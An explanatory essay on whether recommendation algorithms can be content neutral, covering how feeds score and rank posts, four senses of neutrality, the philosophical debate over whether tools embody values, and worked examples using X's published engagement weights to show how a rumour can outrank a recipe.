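# Is a Recommendation or Optimization Algorithm Ever Content Neutral?

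## What would it mean for an algorithm to be content neutral?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender system, is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user of an online service sees, and in what order. Companies that run these systems often call them neutral, and some judges have described them in similar terms. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Nelson (2026) wrote for a US appeals court in April that Facebook's system of rewarding posts with likes, shares and comments was neutral on its face. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026), a trial judge in California, wrote in August that the personalised feeds of Meta, TikTok and YouTube were "merely a mirror" of their users' interests.

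"Neutral" has at least four meanings in this debate, and an algorithm can be neutral in one sense but not another. Knowing roughly what happens between opening an app and seeing the first post helps explain why.

### How a feed works

YouTube alone hosts 20 billion videos, so no system can weigh every item (a post or video) for every user. The software starts by gathering candidates. The code X released in May for its "For You" feed takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds strangers' posts that a machine-learning model rates as similar to what the user has responded to before (X, 2026). Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted.

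A model then estimates how likely this user is to like each remaining candidate, reply to it, repost it, linger over it and so on. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities, including the chance that the user will block the author or report the post. Meta uses similar predictions for likes, comments and whether a user will finish a video.

The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much that kind of response counts, and adds the results into one score. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights, so a post that will probably annoy the user loses points. The software then sorts the candidates by score, removes spam and gore, and shows the top ones.

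Sorting affects what people see even when it removes no posts, because few people scroll to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* cites this figure to explain why ranking matters even when a feed contains only posts from accounts the user chose to follow.

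These models predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. In most feeds, engagement is also the objective, the quantity that designers tell the system to maximise. A company may care about revenue, user satisfaction or civic life, but nobody can measure how much showing one post to one person contributes to any of those. Designers choose engagement because they can measure it for every post within seconds. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes engagement as a proxy and says developers know its limits.

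An optimizer is the procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on the objective. In the feed above, the final search is just a sort. A much larger search happens earlier, in training, when another optimizer repeatedly adjusts the prediction model so that its predictions better match what users did.

An algorithm's objective is separate from its optimizer, and people can change one without changing the other. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time. Sorting by score works the same way under either objective, but different videos come out on top. Similarly, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences instead of engagement reduced angry and partisan content,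 though it may also have strengthened echo chambers. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, classifies designers' goals along four dimensions: how intense a response the feed is meant to provoke, how narrowly it targets individual tastes, how much unfamiliar material it introduces, and how strongly it favors recent material.

Anyone who claims that a feed's results are neutral, or that they favour some kind of item, is comparing the feed with another one, called the baseline. Amplification means showing a kind of content more than the baseline would.

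Suppose a user follows accounts whose posts are 10% political. Across the whole platform, 5% of posts are political, and among the posts she has clicked on, 30% are. If an engagement ranking gives her a feed that is 20% political, the political share is twice that of a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first), four times that of a random sample of the platform's posts, and a third lower than that of the posts she has clicked on.

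Researchers choose different baselines. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants, and their control group saw each platform's default ranking. That was a sensible choice for studying what would happen if platforms changed their rankings. Against that baseline, however, the default ranking amplifies nothing by definition.

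### Four senses of "neutral"

A rule is input neutral if it does not use an item's content, meaning its words, images or sound. Sorting posts by time of posting is input neutral, but deleting every post that contains the word "vaccine" is not. Anyone with access to the code can, in principle, check whether a rule is input neutral, but they must first decide which part of the system to check. X's release describes a score based on predicted responses, with no hand-written features for relevance. It also contains classifiers that detect spam and sort posts into categories, and a filter for violence and gore. The scoring step may count as input neutral, but the feed as a whole does not.

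A rule is purpose neutral if the people who adopted it did not choose it in order to favour or disfavour any content. A platform that ranks by watch time because watch time sells advertising meets this test. Davila's example is a platform that shows a user cat videos because it predicts that she will watch them; its executives need have no opinion about cats. A platform that demotes every account less than a year old because the supporters of a new political party have just joined does not meet the test, although its rule uses only a date. The code alone cannot show whether a rule is purpose neutral, because two companies could run identical code for different reasons.

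An algorithm is outcome neutral if its results give each kind of content the same share it has under a stated baseline. For example, if sport fills 12% of the baseline feed, a ranking that also gives sport 12% is outcome neutral towards it, while one that gives sport 25% is not.

Besides a baseline, this test requires someone to decide what counts as a kind. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), a philosophical study of the idea, gives the example of a newspaper that can interview only one presidential candidate and decides to choose at random. Two Democrats and four Republicans are running. If the newspaper gives each candidate an equal chance, one in six, then the chance that a Republican gets the interview is four in six. If it gives each party an equal chance, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. With these numbers, the newspaper can be neutral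 between candidates or between parties but not both, however fair the random draw is.

Value neutrality is the most philosophical sense of the four. Something is value neutral if it embodies no values itself, so that moral judgement applies only to the uses people make of it. Defenders of the idea might point to a blank text box, which accepts a recipe as readily as a threat. A photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes fails, because its makers built the protection of the currency into the machine. (Whether any tool passes is an old dispute in the philosophy of technology.)

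Phillips-Brown uses the photocopier to illustrate his own definition of neutrality, which matches none of these four exactly. He calls a system neutral only if no value outside its aim affects its results. A copier's aim is copying, and a search engine's is relevance. This definition is stricter than purpose neutrality in one respect, because it rules out the influence of a company's financial interests as well as its politics. It is more lenient in another, because it accepts a system's aim even if the aim itself favours someone.

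### Four feeds, four tests

The table applies the four senses to a lottery that draws from everything on the platform at random, a chronological feed, an engagement ranking, and a newspaper front page chosen by a human editor.

| Feed | Input | Purpose | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Passes | Passes, if the operator wanted no particular result | On average, passes against the whole platform; usually fails against a user's own history | Disputed |
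| Chronological feed | Passes | Passes, if the operator wanted no particular result | Passes when it is itself the baseline; usually fails against the whole platform | Disputed |
| Engagement ranking | Passes, if the score uses behaviour alone | Passes, if the operator wants only engagement | Fails against a chronological feed whenever some kinds of item draw more engagement | Disputed |
| Editor's front page | Fails | Fails | Fails against the day's incoming stories, unless the editor copies their proportions | Fails |

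*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) offers some evidence for the lottery's failure in the outcome column, which may seem odd because many people think of random choice as perfectly neutral. The study measured how often different recommenders showed items with content warnings, such as those for blood and gore, relative to each user's own history. On one of its two datasets, the random recommender amplified such items the most and a personalised recommender amplified them the least. On the other, a recommender that gave everybody the most popular items amplified them the most. Presumably many users avoid gore, so their histories contain less of it than a random draw from the collection would.

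A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often. If someone follows a newspaper that posts forty times a day and a friend who posts once, the newspaper will fill forty of every forty-one places in the feed. Nobody intended that, and no rule mentions newspapers. Whether it counts as favouring the newspaper depends on the baseline used for comparison.

The engagement ranking shows most clearly how a rule can pass two tests and fail a third. The plaintiffs were members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority, and Nelson's opinion illustrates their claim with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and a false, inflammatory rumour about the Rohingya. According to the plaintiffs, readers argue over the rumour and share it, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more rumours and fewer recipes. The plaintiffs did not allege that Facebook preferred rumours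 to recipes or that its algorithm treated posts about the Rohingya differently from other posts. If their account is right, the ranking was neutral in input and purpose but far from neutral in outcome.

Phillips-Brown gives an example of the same combination that doesn't involve angry readers. A page's relevance to a search depends partly on salience, roughly how much people already talk about the page's subject. If a search engine's designers give salience a heavy weight, even with no political motive, the engine will tend to push down pages about a little-known political party, which then stays little known. Phillips-Brown thinks the party would still have some standing to complain, because the designers could just as well have chosen a lighter weight.

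In the reverse case, a selection method fails on input neutrality but passes on outcome neutrality. Suppose a local paper receives a hundred letters about a planned bypass, eighty in favour and twenty against, and has room for ten. An editor who wants the page to reflect the letters received prints eight in favour and two against. To do so, she has to read the letters and sort them by opinion, which input neutrality forbids. If she had picked ten unopened envelopes at random, she would have been input neutral, but about one time in ten she would have printed no letters against the bypass.

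The "disputed" entries under value neutrality reflect disagreement about whether a tool can embody values, not details of the feeds. Those who think it can will say that newest-first ordering builds in a preference for recent posts and that engagement ranking builds in a preference for whatever holds attention. Those who think it cannot will reply that these preferences belong to the companies that deploy the software.

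### How arguments change the subject

In most disputes over neutral algorithms, people switch between senses of "neutral" without saying so. Phillips-Brown quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results in a neutral way. Pichai's reason was that Google goes by the keyword and by relevance, so he was talking about how the ranking works and what it is for. Phillips-Brown also quotes the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who had written a year earlier that no algorithm is morally neutral. Her claim is about values, so someone could accept both claims.

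In the 2023 US Supreme Court hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube recommending videos by the terrorist group ISIS, two justices treated neutrality differently. Justice Thomas asked about an algorithm that works the same way for pilaf recipes as for ISIS videos, which is a question about input. Justice Sotomayor was concerned with purpose. She said that if a company designed its algorithm with ISIS to help the group recruit, that would be collusion, not a neutral algorithm. Phillips-Brown reads both remarks as expressing one idea, that a neutral system serves its aim and nothing else. That reading seems too generous. A company in league with ISIS could adopt an ordinary engagement formula precisely because it expected the formula to spread recruitment videos widely. Its algorithm would pass Thomas's test but fail Sotomayor's.

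The sense of "content neutral" a writer uses doesn't show which side they are on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported California against the platforms before Davila, calls maximising engagement "content-agnostic", as a platform's own lawyers might. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* says that recommendation algorithms "inevitably amplify some speech and suppress others". EPIC is describing the ranking's inputs and AI Snake Oil its outputs, so the two claims may both be true.

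## Are tools in general morally neutral?

Philosophers debated whether tools are value neutral long before recommender systems existed, mostly using guns, bridges and park benches as examples. The value neutrality thesis holds that all tools are value neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the thesis with an instrumental view of technology, in which inventions extend what people can do and users are to blame for any harm.

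Many people find it obvious that tools are morally neutral. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Fry's example was GPS, which was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizza. But most philosophers of technology reject this view, and few have defended it at length. Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech did so in a 2014 chapter that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

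A kitchen knife and a speed bump are useful test cases for these arguments. The knife can slice bread or wound someone, and it lies in a drawer until somebody picks it up. The speed bump jolts everyone who drives over it fast, whether or not anybody is thinking about road safety at the time.

### Pitt's challenge

Pitt claims that technological artifacts, things people make in order to do something, "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He recognizes that defining values as something only people can have would settle the question in his favor, and he promises not to do that. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which moves them to act. For example, a town council that values safe streets prefers fewer collisions and acts to bring that about.

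Pitt then asks critics to show him where the value is. Suppose the designer of an overpass wanted to keep certain people out. The plans give the clearance above the road and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why the clearance should count as a human value and the depth as a mere measurement. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either, since it consists of bricks, stone and pavement, and values have no colour or weight. A critic might say that values are a non-physical kind of property, as the philosopher G. E. Moore thought goodness was. Pitt replies that this critic still can't say where in the bridge the property is, and so is speaking in metaphors.

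Pitt's other main argument starts from the idea that nobody can decide anything without values. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* illustrates this with an engineer choosing between a proven method of casting concrete ceilings and a much cheaper one. How much evidence of safety she demands before switching depends on how much she cares about safety and cost. Any artifact results from many such decisions by many people, so if it embodied values, it would have to embody a great many, some of them contradictory. Users then add their own. Pitt's example is his university's football stadium, which brings the president prestige, gives the players a route to a professional career, and may strike other people as an insult to what a university is for. Pitt's point is that it is unclear whose value the stadium would embody.

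So critics face a dilemma. Either artifacts contain no values, or they contain them only in the sense that everything people do reflects values, in which case it is pointless to say so about a particular object. Costa and Andrade (2024) note in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* that Pitt said he was mainly defending the second, weaker claim.

That makes him harder to refute. Heyndels targets the claim that no artifact could possibly embody a value, which one good counterexample would disprove. To answer the weaker claim, a critic must also explain why an object embodies a particular value and not one of the many others that went into making it.

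### The low bridges

The best-known counterexample comes from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner described some two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island. They were built for Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner argued that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from the beaches, so he had the bridges built too low for buses. In his view, the exclusion was part of the structure itself, because the bridges kept buses out whatever later officials wanted.

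The history is shaky. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story counterfactual and traces it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and with a regional planner who, almost half a century after the event, remembered pulling over and measuring a bridge with his arm. A forum thread named after Winner's essay, *Do artifacts have politics?*, quotes a *Washington Post* article on Joerges's further objection that all parkways of the period had low bridges. Joerges still considered Moses a "structural racist", but if this objection is right, the height of the bridges is poor evidence of Moses's own intentions.

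The philosophical argument does not have to depend on this history. Heyndels points out that anyone who claims artifacts cannot embody values must account for possible bridges as well as real ones, and somebody could build a bridge for the reason Winner gave. Pitt's case doesn't depend on the history either. He is willing to grant that Moses had racist intentions, but replies that they were in Moses's head. He adds that if a manufacturer had seen a market for lower buses, Black passengers could have ridden to the beach under the same bridges.

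The lower buses show that a bridge excludes people only in combination with other things, such as tall buses and families without cars. Joerges reports a similar view from the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom the power of things lies in their associations with other things. But nearly every property we care about depends on other things in this way. A key opens a door only if the door has the matching lock, but the key still helps explain why the door opens.

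A speed bump illustrates Winner's point more easily, because councils say openly why they install them. Once installed, the bump slows traffic without further instructions. The knife, by contrast, doesn't favour any arrangement of society that its maker wanted. Pitt would say that the value belongs to the council and not to the bump, though he could still accept that the bump affects drivers. Joerges also accepts that objects constrain people, remarking that anyone who disputes that a wall keeps people out will come away with a bleeding head. The disagreement is over whether it adds anything to say that the wall, as well as its builder, has a value.

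### Identifying values in objects

Miller and Heyndels both reconstruct Pitt's challenge as an argument with two premises:

1. An artifact embodies values, in more than a trivial sense, only if someone could identify those values from the artifact.
2. Nobody can identify values from an artifact.

Miller rejects both premises. He argues against the first that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether people can detect it. Some values are effective precisely because few people notice them. Dividers on city benches stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. Heyndels thinks this objection fails because premise 1 requires only that somebody with the right knowledge could identify the value. Someone who can't program couldn't tell from Twitter's code whether the company boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. Heyndels is right about this, so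 the dispute depends mainly on premise 2.

Miller also suggests that premise 1 rests partly on Pitt's definition of value. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that moves someone to act. Only creatures with minds can have such endorsements, so the thesis becomes true by definition, which Pitt promised to avoid. Miller therefore proposes that a value is any basis for ranking states of affairs by how desirable they are. Heyndels agrees with Miller's objection but counts it against premise 2. He also describes the mistake slightly differently, saying that Pitt confuses a value such as fairness, which people endorse, with the act of endorsing it.

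Against premise 2, Miller points out that some design documents state which values a product is meant to serve. He also argues that an artifact itself embodies values if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A speed bump outside a school easily meets these conditions, because slowing cars serves safety, the ridge slows them, and hardly anyone would have another reason to put it there. A knife doesn't embody violence, because its sharp edge is equally necessary for cutting carrots.

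The bench is a less clear example than Miller suggests, since dividers also serve as armrests for people who need help standing up. Miller also says his test gives only a sufficient condition. The test misses a case he cares about, an HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Nobody designed a feature for that purpose, but Miller thinks the failure still revealed the makers' tacit assumptions about who their users were.

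Pitt can reply that the test assumes what he denies. It starts from a "value-laden function", and the speed bump has that function only because the council wants slow cars.

Heyndels answers this reply with an argument about what artifacts are. A description of a car that mentions only its mass, shape and position can't distinguish a working car from a broken one. To call it broken, we have to know what it is for. So anyone who describes an artifact as an artifact must mention its function and the intentions behind that function. Researchers often discover functions. Biologists found out what hearts do, and historians investigate why planners built what they built. The dispute over Moses's bridges is an empirical dispute about a function. Intentions can be good or bad, so Heyndels concludes that people can identify moral values from artifacts by the ordinary methods of history and social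 science, and that premise 2 is therefore false.

This answers Pitt's questions about colour and weight. Someone could likewise ask where in a bridge's bricks its function is, yet the bridge is plainly for crossing.

Heyndels's argument also helps with the problem of too many values. Costa and Andrade observe that we can't tell what a thing is for from its makers' motives. An engineer may design speed bumps to pay her mortgage, but the bumps aren't for paying mortgages. A thing also keeps its function when people use it for something else, so a chair thrown in a fight is still for sitting on. Function therefore gives us a non-arbitrary way to pick one value from the hundred. This works well for the speed bump but badly for the stadium, which may have several functions at once.

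Pitt can still say that all this is a fact about people, that a thing's makers had a good or bad purpose, and that "the bump embodies safety" is shorthand for that history. Heyndels comes close to agreeing when he writes that the values in artifacts derive from what humans do, or culpably fail to notice, and that humans are the ones we should hold responsible.

### Is the disagreement only verbal?

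Miller denies that tools are in general morally neutral, and one of his two reasons is that objects outlast decisions. If a council changes its mind about speeding, the speed bumps it installed will still be there. New York's subway has many staircases and few lifts, and making it accessible to disabled people would mean digging much of it up again, however much the city now wants to. Miller argues that if values last in objects after the people who held them have gone, then saying that an object embodies a value is more than the trivial claim that its makers had values. He acknowledges that laws and habits also resist change, but holds that large physical systems are especially hard to replace.

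Miller's other reason concerns what it is acceptable to build. He draws on the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. Unlike ordinary crematorium furnaces, the camps' furnaces had extra chambers for speed and didn't keep the ashes of different bodies apart. If such a furnace were neutral, Miller says, an engineer would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones before refusing to build it, which would make the case against it weaker than it should be.

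The argument from durability is more convincing than this one. A defender of neutrality can reply that the engineer knows what the furnaces are for, and that near-certainty about a monstrous use is reason enough to refuse.

### Designers' aims and users' options

In the same 2014 volume as Pitt's chapter, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed two conditions for an artifact to embody a value, which Costa and Andrade quote. They hold that an artifact embodies a value if its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value in suitable circumstances, and if its designers designed it for that value. Neither good intentions nor good effects are therefore enough on their own.

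Van de Poel and Kroes concede to Pitt that a knife is morally neutral. Its function is to cut, and the good that comes of cutting, such as dinner or a successful operation, is separate from that function. They think a sea dike is different, because its function is to protect people from floods, which is almost the same as keeping them safe. A speed bump is closer to the dike, though slowing a car is one step further removed from protecting a child.

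They also distinguish the value designers intend, the value an artifact embodies and the value its use realises. A speed bump made of soft foam that flattens under the first truck has only the intended value. A solid bump that drivers avoid by swerving onto the pavement embodies safety, but its use does not realise that value. They can therefore reply to Pitt that lower buses would have changed what the bridges achieved but not what they embodied.

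Their second condition has the odd consequence that a ridge of asphalt left behind by a careless road crew embodies no concern for safety, even if it has exactly the shape of a speed bump and slows cars just as well, because nobody designed it for that. Pitt could reasonably take this as an admission that the value was in the designers all along.

Michael Klenk's "How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?" (2021) argues that the values an object embodies don't depend on its designers' intentions. If they did, Klenk objects, observers often couldn't tell what the values were, and the values could never change after the design was finished. He bases them instead on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or more likely for particular people in particular circumstances. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. Klenk says an object embodies a value when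 people have reason to value what it affords. On this account, a ridge in the road that slows cars by accident can embody the same value as a speed bump built to slow them.

Heyndels replies that the intentions of users count as well as those of designers, so an object's value can change if most of its later uses differ morally from its original purpose. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but people went on making it partly for that purpose.

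On Klenk's account, the knife is no longer neutral. It affords both chopping and stabbing, so it seems to embody something good and something bad, and Pitt's problem of too many values returns. The best response is that affordances come in degrees. A speed bump makes nearly every driver slow down, while a kitchen knife leads very few of its owners to stab anyone.

How strongly an object affords something also depends on who is using it. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero. Finding out what guns in general encourage would require comparing what large numbers of people do with and without them, not just two people's memories. Pitt could accept any result, since a change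 in probability is a fact, and he'd say that people are the ones who approve of it or regret it.

### Making wrongs cheaper

The philosopher John Danaher sets out David Morrow's 2014 argument in an essay for IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology. Morrow takes neutrality to mean that a technology can have bad consequences only if its users have morally condemnable preferences or don't know what they are doing. Likewise, good consequences require decent preferences or ignorance. His argument doesn't require anyone to find a value in an object.

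Morrow says technology mostly works by making some actions easier. For example, a woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre because a Broadway show would take nine hours out of her day. If a fast train cuts that to five, she goes to Broadway instead, even though her tastes haven't changed.

Making actions easier can do harm even when everyone's preferences are decent. Fishermen who all want to earn a living can empty a sea with industrial trawlers, which they could hardly do with rods. Instant entertainment makes it easier for people who want both a pleasant evening and a good pension to choose the evening. Danaher admits to losing days of work to social media and video streaming. These technologies can lead to harm without anyone wanting anything wicked, so they aren't neutral by Morrow's definition.

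Danaher doubts that the users are quite so innocent, because a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and does it anyway deserves some blame. Morrow answers that people can be morally required to do only so much, and that nobody should plan technology on the assumption that everyone will act like a saint. Both could be right, since a fisherman might be slightly to blame for a disaster that is mostly due to cheap trawling.

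The knife is a weak objection to neutrality as Morrow defines it, because although it makes stabbing easier, people who stab others usually have condemnable preferences. The speed bump is a stronger objection, because it makes drivers behave well even if they don't care about children at all and know exactly what the bump is for. A defender could plausibly answer that the bump's real user is the council, whose preferences are decent. But this means that the people who use a tool may be different from the people it acts on.

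Pitt can accept Morrow's whole argument, because Morrow never claims that a trawler contains a value. Pitt defends a different thesis from the one Morrow attacks. Anyone worried about what a technology will do to a society of ordinary people should care more about Morrow's target.

### Later defences

Pitt restated his position in 2023. According to Mirzamohammad and Taqavi, in *The Ethics of Technology*, he still required values to be empirically detectable and held that only users give artifacts moral significance, when they use them. Costa and Andrade discuss his treatment of face recognition programs, which have worked better on white faces than on others. Pitt thinks the bias came from the programmers, through the instructions and data they supplied.

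Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers might have been entirely free of bias and still produced a program that fails on darker faces, for example because they never thought about the matter. If so, the program's defect can't simply be a copy of a defect in its makers. Pitt could call the omission itself a human failing. But that failing would be carelessness, which needn't involve favouring any race, whereas the program's defect is that it works worse for some races than for others.

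Heyndels describes a fallback position that Pitt didn't adopt, that artifacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. He doubts that anyone could add up these values, or that they would always cancel out. The claim that *some* artifacts are neutral is much easier to defend, and the critics accept it. Heyndels says that opponents of the neutrality thesis may agree that particular examples are neutral, and Costa and Andrade say that artifacts are sometimes neutral and sometimes not.

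### Software that chooses

A recommender system's function is to rank some items above others, and nobody can fully specify that function without saying what should count in an item's favour. A knife maker, by contrast, doesn't have to decide what people will cut. The part of a feed most like a knife is the sorting routine, which will order any list of numbers. Once a company adds a scoring formula and switches the system on, it is more like a speed bump, because it affects everyone who opens the app.

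Pitt's challenge to point to the value is also easier to meet with code than with an overpass. In the formula that X released, one can point to the negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. Pitt would presumably answer, much as he did about the overpass, that a weight is only a number. But Miller's test applies well here, because it is hard to think of a reasonable justification for subtracting points for reports other than sparing users what they object to. A positive weight on likes is harder to interpret, because it might serve users' enjoyment, advertising revenue or both. The problem of too many values therefore remains for the part of the formula that people argue about most.

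The debate therefore does little to support companies' argument that their ranking is neutral because it is a tool. The strongest versions of the thesis apply to the sorting routine, and possibly to the formula considered as a string of numbers. They don't apply to the decision to rank by that formula, which on Pitt's own view is the company's use of the tool.

Miller's definition counts any basis for ranking as a value, so under it a feed embodies values almost automatically, which is nearly as easy a win as the one Pitt renounced. The definition leaves open whether a preference for recent posts or long viewing is a *moral* value, which probably depends on how the preference affects people. Miller's argument from durability is also weaker for software, since a company can change a weight far more easily than a city can rebuild its subway. And the debate over bumps and bridges doesn't cover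 how a recommender is trained, where Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds further value-laden choices.

A feed can embody values without favouring any kind of content. A speed bump reflects a concern for safety, yet it applies to every driver. Its effects can still be unequal, since it delays a fast ambulance more than a slow tractor.

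## How can a ranking rule that never reads a post favour some kinds of post?

An engagement formula does the same arithmetic on every post, yet it ranks some kinds of post far above others because people respond differently to different posts and the company has decided how much each type of response counts. This can happen even if nobody intends it and no line of code mentions a topic.

### The standard score

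For each user *u* and each item *i*, the usual formula is

S(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(u, i)

Here *a* ranges over the actions the system tracks, pₐ(u, i) is the predicted probability of each action and wₐ is its weight. In the basic formula the weights are the same for every post, so two posts can score differently only if their predicted probabilities differ.

X was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the version released in March 2023, when X was still Twitter, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change these weights often, and that Twitter had already revised the file once since publishing it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found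 thirty weights in the next major release, in September 2025, all given as 0.0 because X kept the real values outside the code. X published a rewritten system in January 2026, again without the real values, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*.

X published the weights on 13 August and has revised some of them since. Antipov (2026) lists most of the August weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also lists a bonus for replies between people who follow each other. The December column below comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

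| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
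| Report | −234 | −234 |

An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August, ten times that of a like.

People divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and began to say, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a comment to the code explaining that each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Reports are also, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If the average probability of a like is 5%, the average probability of a report is below 0.005%, so the report term takes off less than 0.012 points on average, while the like term adds 0.025. With a small weight, reports would have no visible effect.

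The same blog post describes adjustments made after the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third post keeps 43.75%, and posts from strangers lose a quarter of theirs. None of these steps requires knowing what a post is about.

### A recipe and a rumour

The numbers below are invented predictions from a model of how one user would respond to the recipe and the rumour in Judge Nelson's opinion. The pattern is plausible, since people like recipes and argue about rumours.

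| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 and a like 1 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Rumour | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The rumour easily outranks the recipe with the first pair of weights and ranks below it with the second, although the posts, the user and her predicted behaviour are the same. The rumour ranks higher when a reply counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as a like. In X's published code that ratio was 27 in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, so the rumour would have ranked higher with either set of weights.

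That leaves out the negative weights, which can matter a lot. With X's August weights, the recipe scores 0.10 and the rumour 0.225. If the user has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the rumour, the rumour loses 0.234 points and its score falls just below zero. The penalty protects people who would object to the rumour but does little to keep it from people who would welcome it, because they are unlikely to report it.

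If the two posts share 1,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of a post to one person) in proportion to the first pair of scores, the recipe gets 308 and the rumour 692. A real feed sorts posts instead of dividing impressions, so this split is only a crude stand-in for what happens across many users. If the predictions are right, the recipe collects about 31 likes and 3 replies, and the rumour about 35 likes and 28 replies. Each viewer is twice as likely to like the recipe, but the rumour gets more likes because more people see it. Anyone who looked only at the totals would think that users preferred the rumour on both counts.

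If the platform then divides the next 1,000 impressions according to the weighted engagement each post has just collected, about 62 points for the recipe and 311 for the rumour, the recipe gets 165 impressions and the rumour 835. In the round after that, the split is 81 to 919, even though no reader's tastes have changed.

X's formula wouldn't compound in this way by itself. It uses predicted probabilities, not past totals, so the second round would again be 308 to 692 unless the predictions changed. Any feedback has to come from elsewhere, such as from retraining the model on the new responses or from writers who notice what does well.

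### When does ranking leave the mix alone?

Suppose 90% of the posts available to a feed are recipes like this one and 10% are rumours. The average score is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.225. If impressions are proportional to scores, each kind's share of the feed is its share of the available posts multiplied by its average score and divided by the overall average. Rumours therefore make up 10% × 0.45 ÷ 0.225 = 20% of the feed, double their share of the available posts.

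For a feed that sorts posts and shows only the top ones, the calculation is nearly the same. By Bayes' rule, a kind's share of the feed is its share of the pool times the chance that a post of that kind is shown, divided by the chance that any post is shown. Either way, a kind keeps its share only if its posts do as well as the average post.

If people's responses to posts are statistically independent of content, knowing what kind of post something is doesn't help you predict how people will respond to it. Any score calculated from responses will then also be unrelated to kind, so each kind will keep its share, apart from random variation, whatever the weights and wherever the cutoff falls. If responses do depend on content, some pattern of responses is more common for one kind than for others, and a rule that selects for that pattern will raise that kind's share.

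The mix can still stay the same when the condition fails, but only by luck or careful tuning. If a reply counts for exactly five thirds as much as a like, the recipe and the rumour both score about 0.117. A small change in either post's probabilities would make the scores unequal. To keep them equal, the company would have to track how recipes and rumours were doing, and somebody would have to sort posts by what they say, just as the newspaper editor who wanted a representative page had to sort letters.

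Whether responses are independent of the kind of post depends on how posts are sorted into kinds. Responses might be unrelated to whether a post is about sport or politics but still depend heavily on whether it is calm or angry. An engagement ranking can predict which posts a user will like only to the extent that her likes depend on something about the posts. So if a ranking does better than a random order, responses must depend on the kind of post under at least one way of sorting them.

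Signals other than engagement can also favour some kinds of post. Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. If subscribers write about cryptocurrency more than other people do, the rule favours posts about cryptocurrency. A filter that removes posts older than 48 hours disadvantages recipes more than news flashes, because a recipe would be just as useful next month.

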